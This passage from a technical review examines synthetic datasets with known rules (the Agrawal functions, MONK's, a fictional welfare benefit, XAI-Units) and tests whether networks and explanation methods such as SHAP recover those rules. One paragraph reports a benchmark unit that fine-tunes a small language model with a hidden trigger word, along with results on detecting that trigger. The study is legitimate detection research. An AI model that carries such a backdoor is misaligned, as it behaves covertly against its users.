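Functions of these features divide the people into Group A and Group B. The 1992 paper has five functions, and Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Database mining*, expanded the set to the ten that later researchers use. Function 2 of the ten uses only age and salary:

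> An applicant is in Group A if age is under 40 and salary is 50,000 to 100,000, if age is 40 to 59 and salary is 75,000 to 125,000, or if age is 60 or over and salary is 25,000 to 75,000. Otherwise, the applicant is in Group B.

At every age, the salaries that qualify for Group A span 50,000 of a 130,000 range, so about 38.5% of people belong to that group. A model that puts everyone in Group B would be 61.5% accurate.

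The generator adds noise in an unusual place. It labels a person first and then shifts the numeric features, replacing a value v with

$$v + r\,p\,a,$$

where a is the width of the feature's range, p is the chosen noise level and r is a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. At p = 5%, a salary moves by at most 3,250 and an age by at most a year and a half. Only people close to a threshold can end up with a label that contradicts their features, so the noise resembles the blurred thresholds of Hind and colleagues more than it does random flips.

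Other functions have boundaries that rules about one feature at a time cannot express. One of the 1992 functions puts a person in Group A if 0.67 × (salary + commission) − 0.2 × loan − 10,000 is above zero, and another adds the equity in the person's house. Agrawal and colleagues compared ID3 with their own interval classifier, a decision tree that can cut a numeric feature into several ranges at once. On the 1992 version of function 2, which consists of ranges, the interval classifier had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 10.5% for ID3. On the equity function, ID3 had the lower error rate, 12.5% compared with 17.5%.

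### From a trained network to if-then rules

Agrawal and colleagues had dismissed neural networks for such work, partly because the function a network learns is hard to read from its weights. Lu, Setiono and Liu's *NeuroRule* (1995) used the same ten functions to show that it can be extracted. Their method trains a network, prunes most of it, and derives if-then rules from what is left.

For function 2, Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 training rows with 5% noise. They cut salary at every 25,000 and age at every ten years, and gave the network a yes/no input for each cut, such as "salary at least 50,000". Similar inputs for the other features and one constant input brought the total to 87. These inputs fed four hidden nodes, which fed two outputs. Lu and colleagues count 386 links in this network, although their formula gives 356.

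A penalty during training pushed unneeded weights towards zero. The pruning algorithm then removed links whose weights were too small to change the classification of a correctly labelled row, or the weakest link if none was small enough. It retrained the network and repeated the process as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. Seventeen links remained, connecting seven inputs to three hidden nodes and the hidden nodes to the outputs. Four of the inputs showed whether salary was at least 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 or 125,000, one showed whether commission was above zero, and two showed whether age was at least 40 or 60.

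A hidden node can output any number between −1 and 1, too many to list. Lu and colleagues therefore grouped the outputs that occurred on the training rows and replaced each with its group's average. This left three values for the first node (−1, 0 and 1), two for the second (0 and 1) and three for the third (−1, 0.24 and 1). They checked that the network was still as accurate with these values. There were then 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, five of which led to Group A.

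Three short statements cover those five combinations. One of them is "Group A if the second node is 0 and the third is −1". The next step is to find which inputs produce those values. The second node is 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40. The third is −1 when commission is zero. Substituting these conditions gives a rule about people:

> Group A if salary is below 100,000, commission is zero and age is below 40.

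The third node is also −1 for people aged 60 or over who earn at least 25,000, but combining that with "below 40" gives a rule nobody can satisfy, so Lu and colleagues dropped that rule. They got three more rules from the other two statements, and anyone no rule covers goes to Group B.

| Extracted rule for Group A | People it covers in the generated table |
|---|---|
| Salary below 100,000, commission zero, under 40 | Under 40, earning 75,000 to 100,000 |
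| Salary at least 25,000, commission above zero, 60 or over | 60 or over, earning 25,000 to 75,000 |
| Salary below 125,000, commission zero, 40 to 60 | 40 to 60, earning 75,000 to 125,000 |
| Salary 50,000 to 100,000, under 40 | Under 40, earning 50,000 to 100,000 |

Together, these rules match function 2 except for people exactly on a boundary, and Lu and colleagues call them identical to it. The first rule is redundant because the fourth covers the same people and more. Three of the four mention commission, which function 2 never uses, because the pruned network has no input for a salary of 75,000. The generator sets commission to zero exactly when salary is at least 75,000, so the network uses commission to detect that threshold. As with the credit union's "coastal" column, the extracted rules and function 2 agree only on rows that the generator can produce. For example, the generator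 would never create a 65-year-old with a salary of 90,000 and a commission of 20,000, whom function 2 puts in Group B and the second extracted rule puts in Group A. Replacing "commission is zero" with "salary is at least 75,000" would make the extracted rules more like function 2 but less accurate as a description of the network.

The setup also partly explains the exact thresholds. Every threshold in function 2 is a multiple of 25,000 in salary or of ten in age, and the researchers had cut the inputs at those points, so the network only had to choose among the cuts. The ten bins that Luck and colleagues used, by contrast, made exact recovery impossible. C4.5, the decision-tree program that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, was not given the cuts and produced thresholds such as 98,469 and 45,910.

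### Accuracy and the number of rules

For function 2, the companion program C4.5rules turned C4.5's tree into 18 rules. Eight of them were for Group A, for which NeuroRule needed four rules and a default. One of the eight depended on loan size and another on house value, both noise features for this function. The pruned network classified all 1,000 test rows correctly, compared with 96% for C4.5. The two methods were much closer across the functions as a whole.

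| Test accuracy (%) on function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| C4.5 | 100 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 91.8 |

Lu and colleagues left out functions 8 and 10 because nearly all the rows fell into one group. C4.5 did better than the networks on the last four functions in the table, where pruning had lowered the networks' training accuracy to 90–92%, close to the permitted minimum. A higher minimum would have kept more links and probably produced longer rules.

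The extracted rules matched the hidden ones on functions 1 to 3 but not on function 4, in which the salary band also depends on education. For Group A of function 4, NeuroRule produced five rules and C4.5rules produced ten, one of which used the make of car. On 10,000 new rows, two of NeuroRule's five rules were always right when they applied, and the other three were right 92.3%, 89.4% and 78.3% of the time.

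Those percentages count only the people whom a rule wrongly puts in Group A. Comparing the five rules with function 4 shows that they also miss about 13% of Group A. They miss everyone under 40 with an education level of 0 or 1 who earns between 25,000 and 50,000, and everyone aged 40 to 59 with a level of 0 or 4 who earns between 100,000 and 125,000. Scoring each rule on the rows it covers can't reveal this gap, because no rule covers these people.

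NeuroRule depends on heavy pruning, because a hidden node with n yes/no inputs can receive up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the method has to work out which of them produce each value. When a node keeps too many links, Lu and colleagues train a second small network to imitate it, then prune that network too. They needed this step for a genetics problem with 60 features but not for the loan applicant functions. Researchers have since tried to extract rules from language models, which are far too large for this kind of enumeration.

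### What happened to the datasets

Both families are still in circulation, though their details have changed. The UCI Machine Learning Repository still distributes the MONK's problems, which it describes as the basis of "a first international comparison of learning algorithms". OpenML, a site that shares datasets and results, merged the original training and test sets so that users could split the data in other ways. Since the test set already contained every robot, the training robots now appear twice. Problem 1 therefore has 556 rows. In ordinary tenfold cross-validation, about 40% of the rows in each test portion have an exact copy among the training rows. In problem 3, the mislabelled robots appear once with each label. The original split, still available on the site as a separate task, is the one to use for any comparison with the 1991 scores.

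The Agrawal functions became a common source of data for work on decision trees that learn from long streams of rows. The description of the rows as loan applicants seems to date from that later work. The 1992 paper mentions only people and groups, whereas MOA, a program for stream learning, offers "ten different pre-defined loan functions". Scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.AGRAWALGenerator* page says the functions "presumably" decide whether to approve a loan. The same page gives the commission rule backwards, with zero commission for salaries below 75,000. Anyone who used that description to check NeuroRule's rules for function 2 would conclude that three of the four were wrong. According to MOA's documentation, its noise follows the original program code, which differs from the description in the 1993 paper, so two studies that report 5% noise on function 2 may not have used the same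 kind of data.

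## The fictional welfare benefit: accurate networks with a wrong rule

On the third of the MONK's problems, a rule learner missed a whole branch of the hidden rule and still scored 97.2%. Two years later, Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, found that neural networks could also decide cases accurately under a made-up law without learning the right rule. Networks attracted researchers in law because they could learn from decided cases, without an expert to explain what a vague term such as "elderly" means in practice. But a legal decision also needs a sound reason, so Bench-Capon examined whether a network that decided cases correctly had learned the right rule.

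### Six conditions and 64 features

His fictional benefit covers pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
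5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The rule uses 12 features. Nine are binary and cover gender, patient type, being the patient's spouse, being absent, and each year of contributions. The other three, age, distance and capital, are integers. In the published version of the data, age and distance range from 0 to 100 and capital ranges from 0 to 10,000. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, for a total of 64.

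Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, rank the conditions by expected difficulty. Being a spouse and not being absent should be the easiest, as each depends on a single yes/no feature. The capital threshold, the count of contributions and the age-gender condition, whose age threshold depends on gender, come next. The patient-distance condition should be the hardest. Living far away counts against the spouse of an in-patient and in favour of the spouse of an out-patient, so a model can't use distance alone to predict whether the condition holds. This pattern is called exclusive-or, as the condition holds when exactly one of the statements "in-patient" and "50 miles or more" is true.

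### Failing one condition or several

If every feature took a random value, only about one applicant in 370 would qualify. Bench-Capon therefore made half of his 2,400 training rows satisfy all six conditions. He divided the other 1,200 into six groups of 200 and made each group fail a different condition.

In the data that later papers call type A, a refused applicant's remaining features are random, so someone in the group that fails the spouse condition may also be 12 years old, have £8,000 in the bank and have paid no contributions. In type B data, refused applicants fail the condition assigned to their group and satisfy the other five.

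A model can do very well on type A data without knowing the whole rule. Suppose it knows k of the six conditions and assumes that everyone satisfies the rest. It wrongly approves an applicant only if the applicant's group fails an unknown condition and the applicant also happens to satisfy all k known ones. If each condition holds half the time by chance, the share of refused applicants that the model approves is

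$$\left(1-\frac{k}{6}\right)\frac{1}{2^k}.$$

For k = 4 this comes to 1/48, or 25 of the 1,200. The model gets everyone else right, including all the qualifying applicants, so its accuracy over 2,400 rows is about 98.95%.

That figure is too low for the published data, because some conditions rarely hold by chance. Only 19% of random applicants have enough contributions, and 30% have low enough capital. With the published feature ranges, a model that ignored the age-gender and patient-distance conditions but applied the other four would score about 99.8% on type A. On type B it would approve a third of the ineligible applicants and score 83.3%.

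### The networks of 1993

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A | Trained on B, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| 2 | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not converge | did not converge |

The one-layer network scored 99.25% on type A tests with either set of training data, so this score doesn't show that one version had learned a much better rule than the other. To see the difference, Bench-Capon made up applicants who satisfied every condition except possibly the age-gender one, varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and plotted the network's output for men and women. He did the same for distance and patient type.

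After training on type A, the networks with one and two layers gave an output close to 1, meaning "qualifies", at every age. All three networks did so at every distance. Only the three-layer network responded to age and gender, and it set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on type A, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant discarding the only one that had learned any of the age condition.

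Training on type B moved the curves much closer to the rule. The output now rose at age 45 for women and 50 for men, 15 years too early for both but with the correct five-year gap. For distance, the output switched at around 40 miles instead of 50, and at that distance the network approved the spouses of both in-patients and out-patients.

### The replication of 2021

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with current software. They had to choose some settings, such as the learning rate, because the 1993 paper omits them. They also trained on 50,000 rows, in case the original networks had seen too little data, and ran everything 50 times with newly generated tables.

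Their main addition was turning Bench-Capon's graphs into dedicated test sets with scores. The age-gender test has 40,000 rows that satisfy the other five conditions, with 1,000 for each of 40 combinations of age and gender. The patient-distance test has the same design. The next table shows their average scores for the network with one hidden layer and the scores of some simple models. The second column gives the number of training rows that fail only the patient-distance condition, calculated from the feature ranges.

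| Model | Rows failing only patient-distance | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | – | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Approves everyone | – | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Knows only conditions 2 to 5 | – | 99.8% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Network, 2,400 type A rows | about 1 | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| Network, 50,000 type A rows | about 22 | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
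| Network, 2,400 type B rows | 200 | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| Network, 50,000 type B rows | about 4,170 | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The network trained on 2,400 type A rows classifies nearly 99% of type A applicants correctly. But it scores lower on the age-gender test than a model that refuses everyone, and its patient-distance score is the same as that of a model that gives every applicant the same answer. Its type B score is well below the 83.3% that a model ignoring both conditions would get, so it must also have made many mistakes about the other four conditions. Steging and colleagues did not build dedicated tests for those four, so the published scores don't show which of them the network got wrong.

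The second column largely explains the last one. Once a network has learned the other five conditions, it can learn that this one matters only from applicants who fail on patient and distance alone. A type A table of 2,400 rows contains about one such applicant. With 50,000 rows there are about 22, and the score rises to 64.44%. A type B table of 2,400 rows has 200, and a network trained on it does far better than one trained on twenty times as many type A rows.

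Training on type B lowered accuracy on type A in the replication, but not in 1993. Accuracy fell from 98.97% to 96.13% with 2,400 rows, but by only 0.16 points with 50,000 rows.

A score of 98.51% on the age-gender test is only about one point higher than a model could get by ignoring gender. The test's ages go up in fives, so gender affects the right answer only at age 60, and a model that approved everyone from 60 would get 39 of the 40 combinations right, or 97.5%. In an extended abstract also titled *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, networks trained on type B averaged 97.66%, which is hardly better. The score therefore can't show that the networks learned the part about gender. The output curves are better evidence, since they turned at 60 for women and 65 for men after training on 50,000 type B rows. The test can't determine the exact thresholds either, because a model that approved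 women from 56 and men from 61 would get a perfect score.

### Other models trained on the same table

Decision trees can also miss conditions. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, trained decision trees on a public file of 2,000 type A rows and reached 99.6% accuracy. Their trees had 11 nodes, and so only five splits. Checking for at least four of the five contributions would alone take 14. Their example explanation uses age, capital, absence, being a spouse and the contribution for one year, but not gender, distance or patient type.

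Readers can at least see what is missing from a tree. But Paulino-Passos and Toni, who were studying a different question, used the size of an explanation as a stand-in for how easy it is to understand. They turned the trees' splits into small networks of past cases that count for or against one another, and the most compact version averaged 4.6 nodes with the same 99.6% accuracy. On this table, a model can score better on size by leaving out conditions. More recently, *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) cites the replication.

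### A simpler benefit and a real law

Steging and colleagues tested whether the two missing conditions were too hard for these networks by reducing the rule to the age-gender and patient-distance conditions and removing all other features, including the noise. A two-layer network trained on 50,000 type A rows then scored 99.88% on the age-gender test and 98.14% on the patient-distance test, so the networks could evidently learn both conditions. The simplification changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Masking by other conditions is a strong candidate, because about 4,800 rows of the simplified table fail only the patient-distance condition, compared with 22 in the full table.

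They also tested a real law. Under the Dutch civil code, a person has a duty to repair damage if five conditions hold: there is damage, the person's act caused it, the act was unlawful, the act can be imputed to the person, and any statute violated was meant to protect against that kind of damage. An act is imputable if any one of three features is present: the person's fault, a cause for which the person is answerable by law, or a cause for which the person is answerable by common opinion. (The formulas in both papers on this dataset swap the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability", but the sizes of the test sets match the statute.) Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible cases, and the person has a duty to repair in 112 of them.

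Networks trained on 5,000 rows, enough to include practically every case, made almost no mistakes. Networks trained on 500 rows scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. On the imputability test they scored 91% to 94%, only slightly better than the 87.5% they would get by answering "duty to repair" every time, since only 16 of the 128 cases are not imputable. If the networks got the other 112 right, as Steging and colleagues report, they were wrong about roughly eight to twelve of those 16.

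Steging and colleagues report an even higher failure rate. They conclude that the network wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of non-imputable cases, because its average output on those cases was 0.875. That doesn't quite fit the accuracy scores, but by either figure the networks largely ignored imputability.

The make-up of the training table again suggests why. The table contained 362 cases, or 35.35% of those possible, which matches all 112 cases with a duty to repair plus 250 different cases without one. If it was built that way, the networks had already seen every positive case in the imputability test. A random selection of 250 negative cases would include about four of the 16 that fail on imputability alone and about 15 of the 56 that fail on unlawfulness alone. The networks did much better on the unlawfulness cases, getting about 13% to 22% of them wrong.

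### What SHAP and LIME showed

Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME can be used without knowing the rule, unlike dedicated tests, so they would be valuable if they could reveal the same faults. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried both methods on the welfare networks in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. They calculated SHAP values for 500 type A applicants and ranked the 64 features by average impact. Because LIME explains one row at a time, they looked at ten LIME explanations per network as a check and found nothing that contradicted SHAP.

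| Training data | What SHAP showed | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A rows | Gender and patient type missing from the top 20, distance no higher than noise | 50.05% |
| 2,400 type B rows | All relevant features high except gender | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type A rows | Patient type and distance high, gender low | 64.44% |
| 50,000 type B rows | All relevant features above the noise | 97.17% |

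SHAP exposed the fault in the network trained on little type A data, since someone who knew which features should matter would have seen at once that patient type was missing. Picking out most of the relevant features from among 52 noise features is also an achievement.

The third row is troubling because the network looks sound judged by its SHAP values, yet it gets more than a third of the patient-distance test wrong. Patient type and distance both rank high, and the low rank of gender is not a concern because gender matters only between the ages of 60 and 64. The network had learned that patient type and distance matter, but not how they work together.

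Steging and colleagues attribute the failure of an older method to exclusive-or. In 1993, Bench-Capon had trained a network in reverse, with the decision as the input and the 64 features as outputs, to see what a typical qualifying applicant looks like. An output near 0.5 meant that a feature had no influence. Being a spouse came out at 0.995, but distance was 0.56 and patient type 0.409, closer to 0.5 than two of the noise features. About half of qualifying applicants are near the hospital, and about half have a spouse who is an in-patient, so both averages will be close to 0.5 however well a network has learned the condition.

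SHAP does better than this, but a short calculation shows where it too runs out. Take applicants who satisfy the other five conditions, half of them with a spouse who is an in-patient and half of them living near the hospital, independently of each other. Under the hidden rule, an applicant who lives near and visits an in-patient qualifies. Learning only one of these two facts leaves the chance of approval at 50%, and learning the second raises it to 100%. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole increase of 0.5, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. For an applicant who lives far away and visits an in-patient, each gets −0.25. Now compare the average size of these values, ignoring the sign, for three different models:

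| Model | Patient-distance test | Average size, patient type | Average size, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hidden rule | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refuses only far-away visitors of in-patients | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Follows the exact opposite of the rule | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ranking the features by the average size of their values gives the same order for a perfect model, a half-right one and one that is always wrong. The values for individual applicants differ between the models, but to work out the rule a reader would have to compare several applicants with different combinations of the two features, and could do that from the model's answers alone. LIME's linear formula has a related limit because it adds a term for distance to a term for patient type, and no such sum can be high for both combinations that qualify and low for both that don't.

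### Giving reasons to a rule learner

One way to repair a wrong rule is to tell the learner why particular cases came out as they did. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) extended CN2, one of the rule learners from the MONK's comparison, so that a row could carry a reason such as "refused because contributions 1, 4 and 5 are missing". At least one learned rule must then cover that row and include the reason among its conditions. Officials usually write down a justification for each decision, so real files contain such reasons, but it is hard to know which of the thousands to read.

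Možina and colleagues used the program's errors to choose which rows an expert would explain. They repeatedly split the training rows, learned rules from one part, and looked for the row that the rules misclassified most often. An expert explained that row, the program learned a new set of rules, and they repeated the process. The people who ran the learning program did not know the hidden rule.

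Their data were 2,400 type A rows with a distance threshold of 750. Given no reasons, CN2 produced six rules for refusing an applicant and scored 99%. Four of the six were right or nearly right: capital above 2,900, age 59 or less, absent, and not a spouse. A fifth covered one of the ten pairs of missing contributions. The sixth, which refused everyone over 89, was wrong, and none of the six used distance.

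After seven reasons, the program had 11 rules and misclassified one of 720 test applicants. The false rule about people over 89 was gone. Two new rules described the patient-distance condition correctly, except that they put the threshold at 735. This was progress, because earlier attempts with other learners had done poorly on that condition, even when the researchers removed the noise features and supplied the age thresholds in advance.

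The rules recover the contributions condition less well than the 99.8% accuracy suggests. The five contribution rules in the final set catch 16 of the 26 ways to miss two or more of the five contributions. The other ten include eight of the ten ways to miss exactly two, so on type B data the program would approve many people who should be refused. The one misclassified test applicant was such a case, an 84-year-old man without contributions 1 and 3. Conditions that depend on a count are awkward to express as if-then rules, as the second MONK's problem had already shown, and Možina and colleagues suggest giving the learner a new feature that adds up the contributions.

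Gender does not appear in the final rules. Every man aged 60 to 64 in the training data also failed some other condition, so leaving gender out caused no errors. The method requires a reason from the expert only when the program makes a mistake, so the expert never had to mention gender. An expert who knew the law could still have volunteered the gender condition.

Možina and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels, citing research suggesting that benefit offices may wrongly decide more than 20% of cases. They replaced some of the training labels with random ones and compared the two programs on clean test rows. With 20% of labels replaced, which makes about 10% of them wrong, plain CN2 scored 88.7% and the version with reasons scored 92.0%. With 40% replaced, the scores were 83.3% and 85.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the version with reasons, because its seven reasons were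 collected using clean data and stayed correct when labels were replaced.

### Tailored training data

Type B data are the other repair, and they worked well for the welfare networks. But to create an applicant who fails exactly one condition, someone has to know all six. Bench-Capon raised this objection himself in 1993. He argued that without knowing the conditions, one can't tell which type of data one has or whether to trust the network's rule.

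Bench-Capon thought it plausible that real files resemble type B, because people tend to claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, and so would usually fail on one or two conditions by a small margin. Steging and colleagues call type A more realistic because its makers control less of the distribution. Bench-Capon's view seems more convincing for this benefit, because a type A table is full of children and people who aren't married to the patient. But it is a guess about who applies, and nobody in this debate has counted actual claims.

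In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij asked whether tailored data would still help when the training table had the defects of real legal records. Instead of the welfare benefit, they used a model, drawn up with legal experts, of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case has 32 yes/no features that determine five issues, and the court finds a violation only if all five hold. A case without a violation could fail on several issues in the ordinary training data, but failed on exactly one in the tailored data.

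They scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 means every answer is right and 0 is no better than guessing. These are averages over 100 runs with 5,000 flawless training rows:

| Test | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on tailored data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
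| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The networks needed much less correction here than on the welfare benefit. Even with ordinary data, they learned the two most complex issues, 3 and 5, fairly well. This may be partly because the domain has no numeric thresholds or noise features. Tailoring improved the results on those two issues and, unlike on the welfare benefit, also raised the score on the ordinary test.

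Steging and colleagues then tested the effects of scarce, inconsistent and missing data. With training tables of 10 to 40,000 rows, tailored data gave better results than ordinary data, and the advantage was largest when there were few rows. To make the records inconsistent, they flipped a share of the feature values without changing the labels. The tailored networks did better on the ordinary test until about 30% of the values were wrong, and tended to do better on the tests of single issues until about 40% were wrong. To simulate missing facts, they replaced values with 0.5, halfway between yes and no. The tailored networks did better at every level of missing data until no facts were left.

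The simulated defects only roughly match real ones. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that flipping labels, or groups of related features, might better reflect the errors in legal records. They also note that real files tend to omit facts that are irrelevant to the case, whereas they removed facts at random. They concede that a program that applied the law directly would outperform the networks when the law is known as fully as it was here.

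## Scoring explanation methods on models whose workings are known

SHAP left patient type out of the top 20 features of the welfare network trained on 2,400 type A rows. This omission is a mistake when scored against the hidden rule, but it is correct for the network, which had not learned the patient-distance condition. This is the blame problem that Rahnama describes.

In Rahnama's illustration, a generator scatters points on a plane in four clusters and gives each cluster a mask marking the features that matter there. The mask for the top-left cluster leaves out the horizontal feature, but a neural network trained on the points uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbour. An explanation that includes the horizontal feature therefore describes the network correctly but scores lower because the mask omits it.

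Tests without a hidden rule can have the same problem. One such test blanks out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. Rahnama describes a photograph in which a network still recognised a bird after its body was blanked out. The test counted this against LIME, which had ranked the body first, but Rahnama blames the network. This case is less convincing than the clusters, since a network that recognises a bird without its body may never have needed the body. Rahnama also finds versions of the problem in tests that scramble a model's weights and in tests that rely on human judges.

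### Classifiers that come with an answer

Riccardo Guidotti's 2021 SENECA framework generates transparent classifiers along with the data. One part of it, SENECA-RC, starts from a formula such as a polynomial. According to Rahnama, SENECA-RC gets the correct attribution for a row by finding the nearest point on the boundary between the classes and taking the slope of the formula there with respect to each feature. Suppose a row belongs to class 1 if x₁² + x₂² is above 1. For the row (3, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), where the slopes are 2 and 0, so x₁ gets all the importance. For the row (0, 3), x₂ gets all of it.

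Slopes can't explain a rule made of thresholds, because the output is flat on both sides of a threshold and jumps at the threshold itself. A second part, SENECA-RB, therefore generates rule-based classifiers. The correct explanation for a row is the rule that applies to it.

Rahnama counts SENECA among the benchmarks with a blame problem, assuming that researchers train a separate model on the generated rows. That step is optional, and Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) skipped it in *Explanations Go Linear* by applying the explanation methods directly to the synthetic classifiers. These classifiers have no weights or layers to examine, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, again including Guidotti, object that they can therefore test only methods that work from inputs and outputs.

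### A unit test for "and"

The handcrafted networks in *XAI-Units* don't have that limit, because gradient methods work on them too. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test does in software. The unit closest to a logical rule is Boolean AND. It has ten inputs, coded +1 for true and −1 for false, and its output M is +1 if all ten are true and −1 otherwise.

The correct attribution compares the row b with a reference row b⁻ that has the opposite output. For a row with output +1, the reference has all inputs false. For a row with output −1, it has all inputs true. If k inputs differ from the reference, each of them gets

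$$a_i=\frac{M(b)-M(b^-)}{k},$$

and the others get zero. When all ten inputs are true, each gets 2/10 = 0.2. When four are false, each of those four gets −2/4 = −0.5. (The printed formula makes the values for false inputs positive, apparently by a slip, since false inputs lower the output.)

The score is the mean squared error over the ten inputs. An explanation that put the whole −2 on one of the four false inputs would be off by 1.5 on that input and by 0.5 on the other three, for an error of 0.3. If the rows are random, an explanation that gave every input zero would have an average error of about 0.092, a useful baseline for the results.

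| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Input × gradient | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| LIME, with a penalty that shortens the formula | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 | 0.187 |

Input × gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the output at the row. An "and" is flat almost everywhere, so the slopes are zero and the method does about as badly as the all-zero explanation. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from the reference to the row, and that path crosses the one region where the output changes. DeepLIFT passes the differences from the reference back through the network and gets the same answer as integrated gradients.

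The two SHAP results are harder to explain. Measured from the same reference, exact Shapley values would match the correct answer, because the false inputs are interchangeable and must share the −2 equally. Shapley value sampling estimates these values from random orders of the features and comes close. KernelSHAP estimates them by regression and scores almost four times worse than an explanation that gives every feature zero. *XAI-Units* attributes the weak results of LIME and KernelSHAP to their use of linear formulas on non-linear models. That makes sense for LIME, but KernelSHAP is the variant of LIME that yields exact Shapley values if it covers every combination of features, so the likelier cause of its weak result is too few samples.

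The trained networks had three hidden layers and learned from 2,600 rows. With random inputs, one row in 1,024 has all ten true, so a training set would contain two or three such rows. A network that always answered "false" would have a mean squared prediction error of about 0.004. The trained networks averaged 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across five trials, so some of them may not have learned the "and" at all. The error of integrated gradients also varied widely between trials, with a mean of 0.044 and a standard deviation of 0.035. Errors in explaining the trained networks could come from either the network or the explanation method, and only the results for the handcrafted networks avoid this ambiguity.

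Testing on models whose workings are known can also reveal faults in explanation software. In another unit, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the prediction and explanation methods should give them zero importance. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular Captum library, had an error of 62.9 on this unit, while every other method had none. Applying DeepLIFT to the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and adding a normalisation step from the original DeepLIFT paper, reduced the error to zero.

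The benchmark also includes a planted rule, for which a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, was fine-tuned to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions of the model responded to the word every time. Removing words one by one and measuring the effect identified the trigger in one version, with a score of 1.000, but hardly at all in the other, with 0.078. One possible reason is that prompts with missing words are unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so following the rule on whole prompts doesn't determine how the model reacts to incomplete ones.

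### Is there one correct attribution?

Even a linear function has several candidates for the correct explanation. Rahnama uses the formula 2x₀ − x₁, whose slopes are 2 and −1 for every row. *OpenXAI* (2022), another benchmark, takes the weights of a logistic regression as the correct explanation, and these are also the same for every row. Rahnama objects that such weights describe the model as a whole, and prefers to multiply each weight by the row's value for that feature. For the row (−1, −1), this gives −2 and 1, so an explanation that matches the slopes has both signs wrong by Rahnama's standard.

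The choice also determines which methods can score best. On the synthetic dataset in *OpenXAI*, plain gradients and integrated gradients both scored a perfect 1.000 on all six measures of agreement with the model's weights. Plain gradients were bound to do so because the gradients of a logistic regression are proportional to its weights.

Interacting features add another choice. One *XAI-Units* network multiplies a number by a weight that depends on a yes/no feature, as when salary counts for more in the credit scores of older clients. Suppose the weight is 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones, and the reference is a young client with a salary of zero. An old client with a salary of 2 units then gets an output of 6.

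| How the 6 is divided | Salary | Being old |
|---|---|---|
| Remove salary first, then age | 6 | 0 |
| Remove age first, then salary | 2 | 4 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 |

All three add up to 6. *XAI-Units* uses the first, so the age feature always gets zero credit, even though age triples the weight on salary. For the handcrafted networks in this unit, the gradient methods had no error, while Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.073, at least partly because it divides the credit between the two features.

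Another unit removes the features in the opposite order. In this unit, a yes/no feature cancels the effect of a number, as when a normal temperature means little because the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The cancelling feature is removed first, so it gets credit for the whole cancellation. Shapley value sampling did best here, with an error of 0.055 compared with 0.175 for the gradient methods, which tend to give both features zero because the network's output is flat where they cancel. Both orders are reasonable, but nothing in the networks requires either, so the scores measure agreement with a convention as well as faithfulness to the model.

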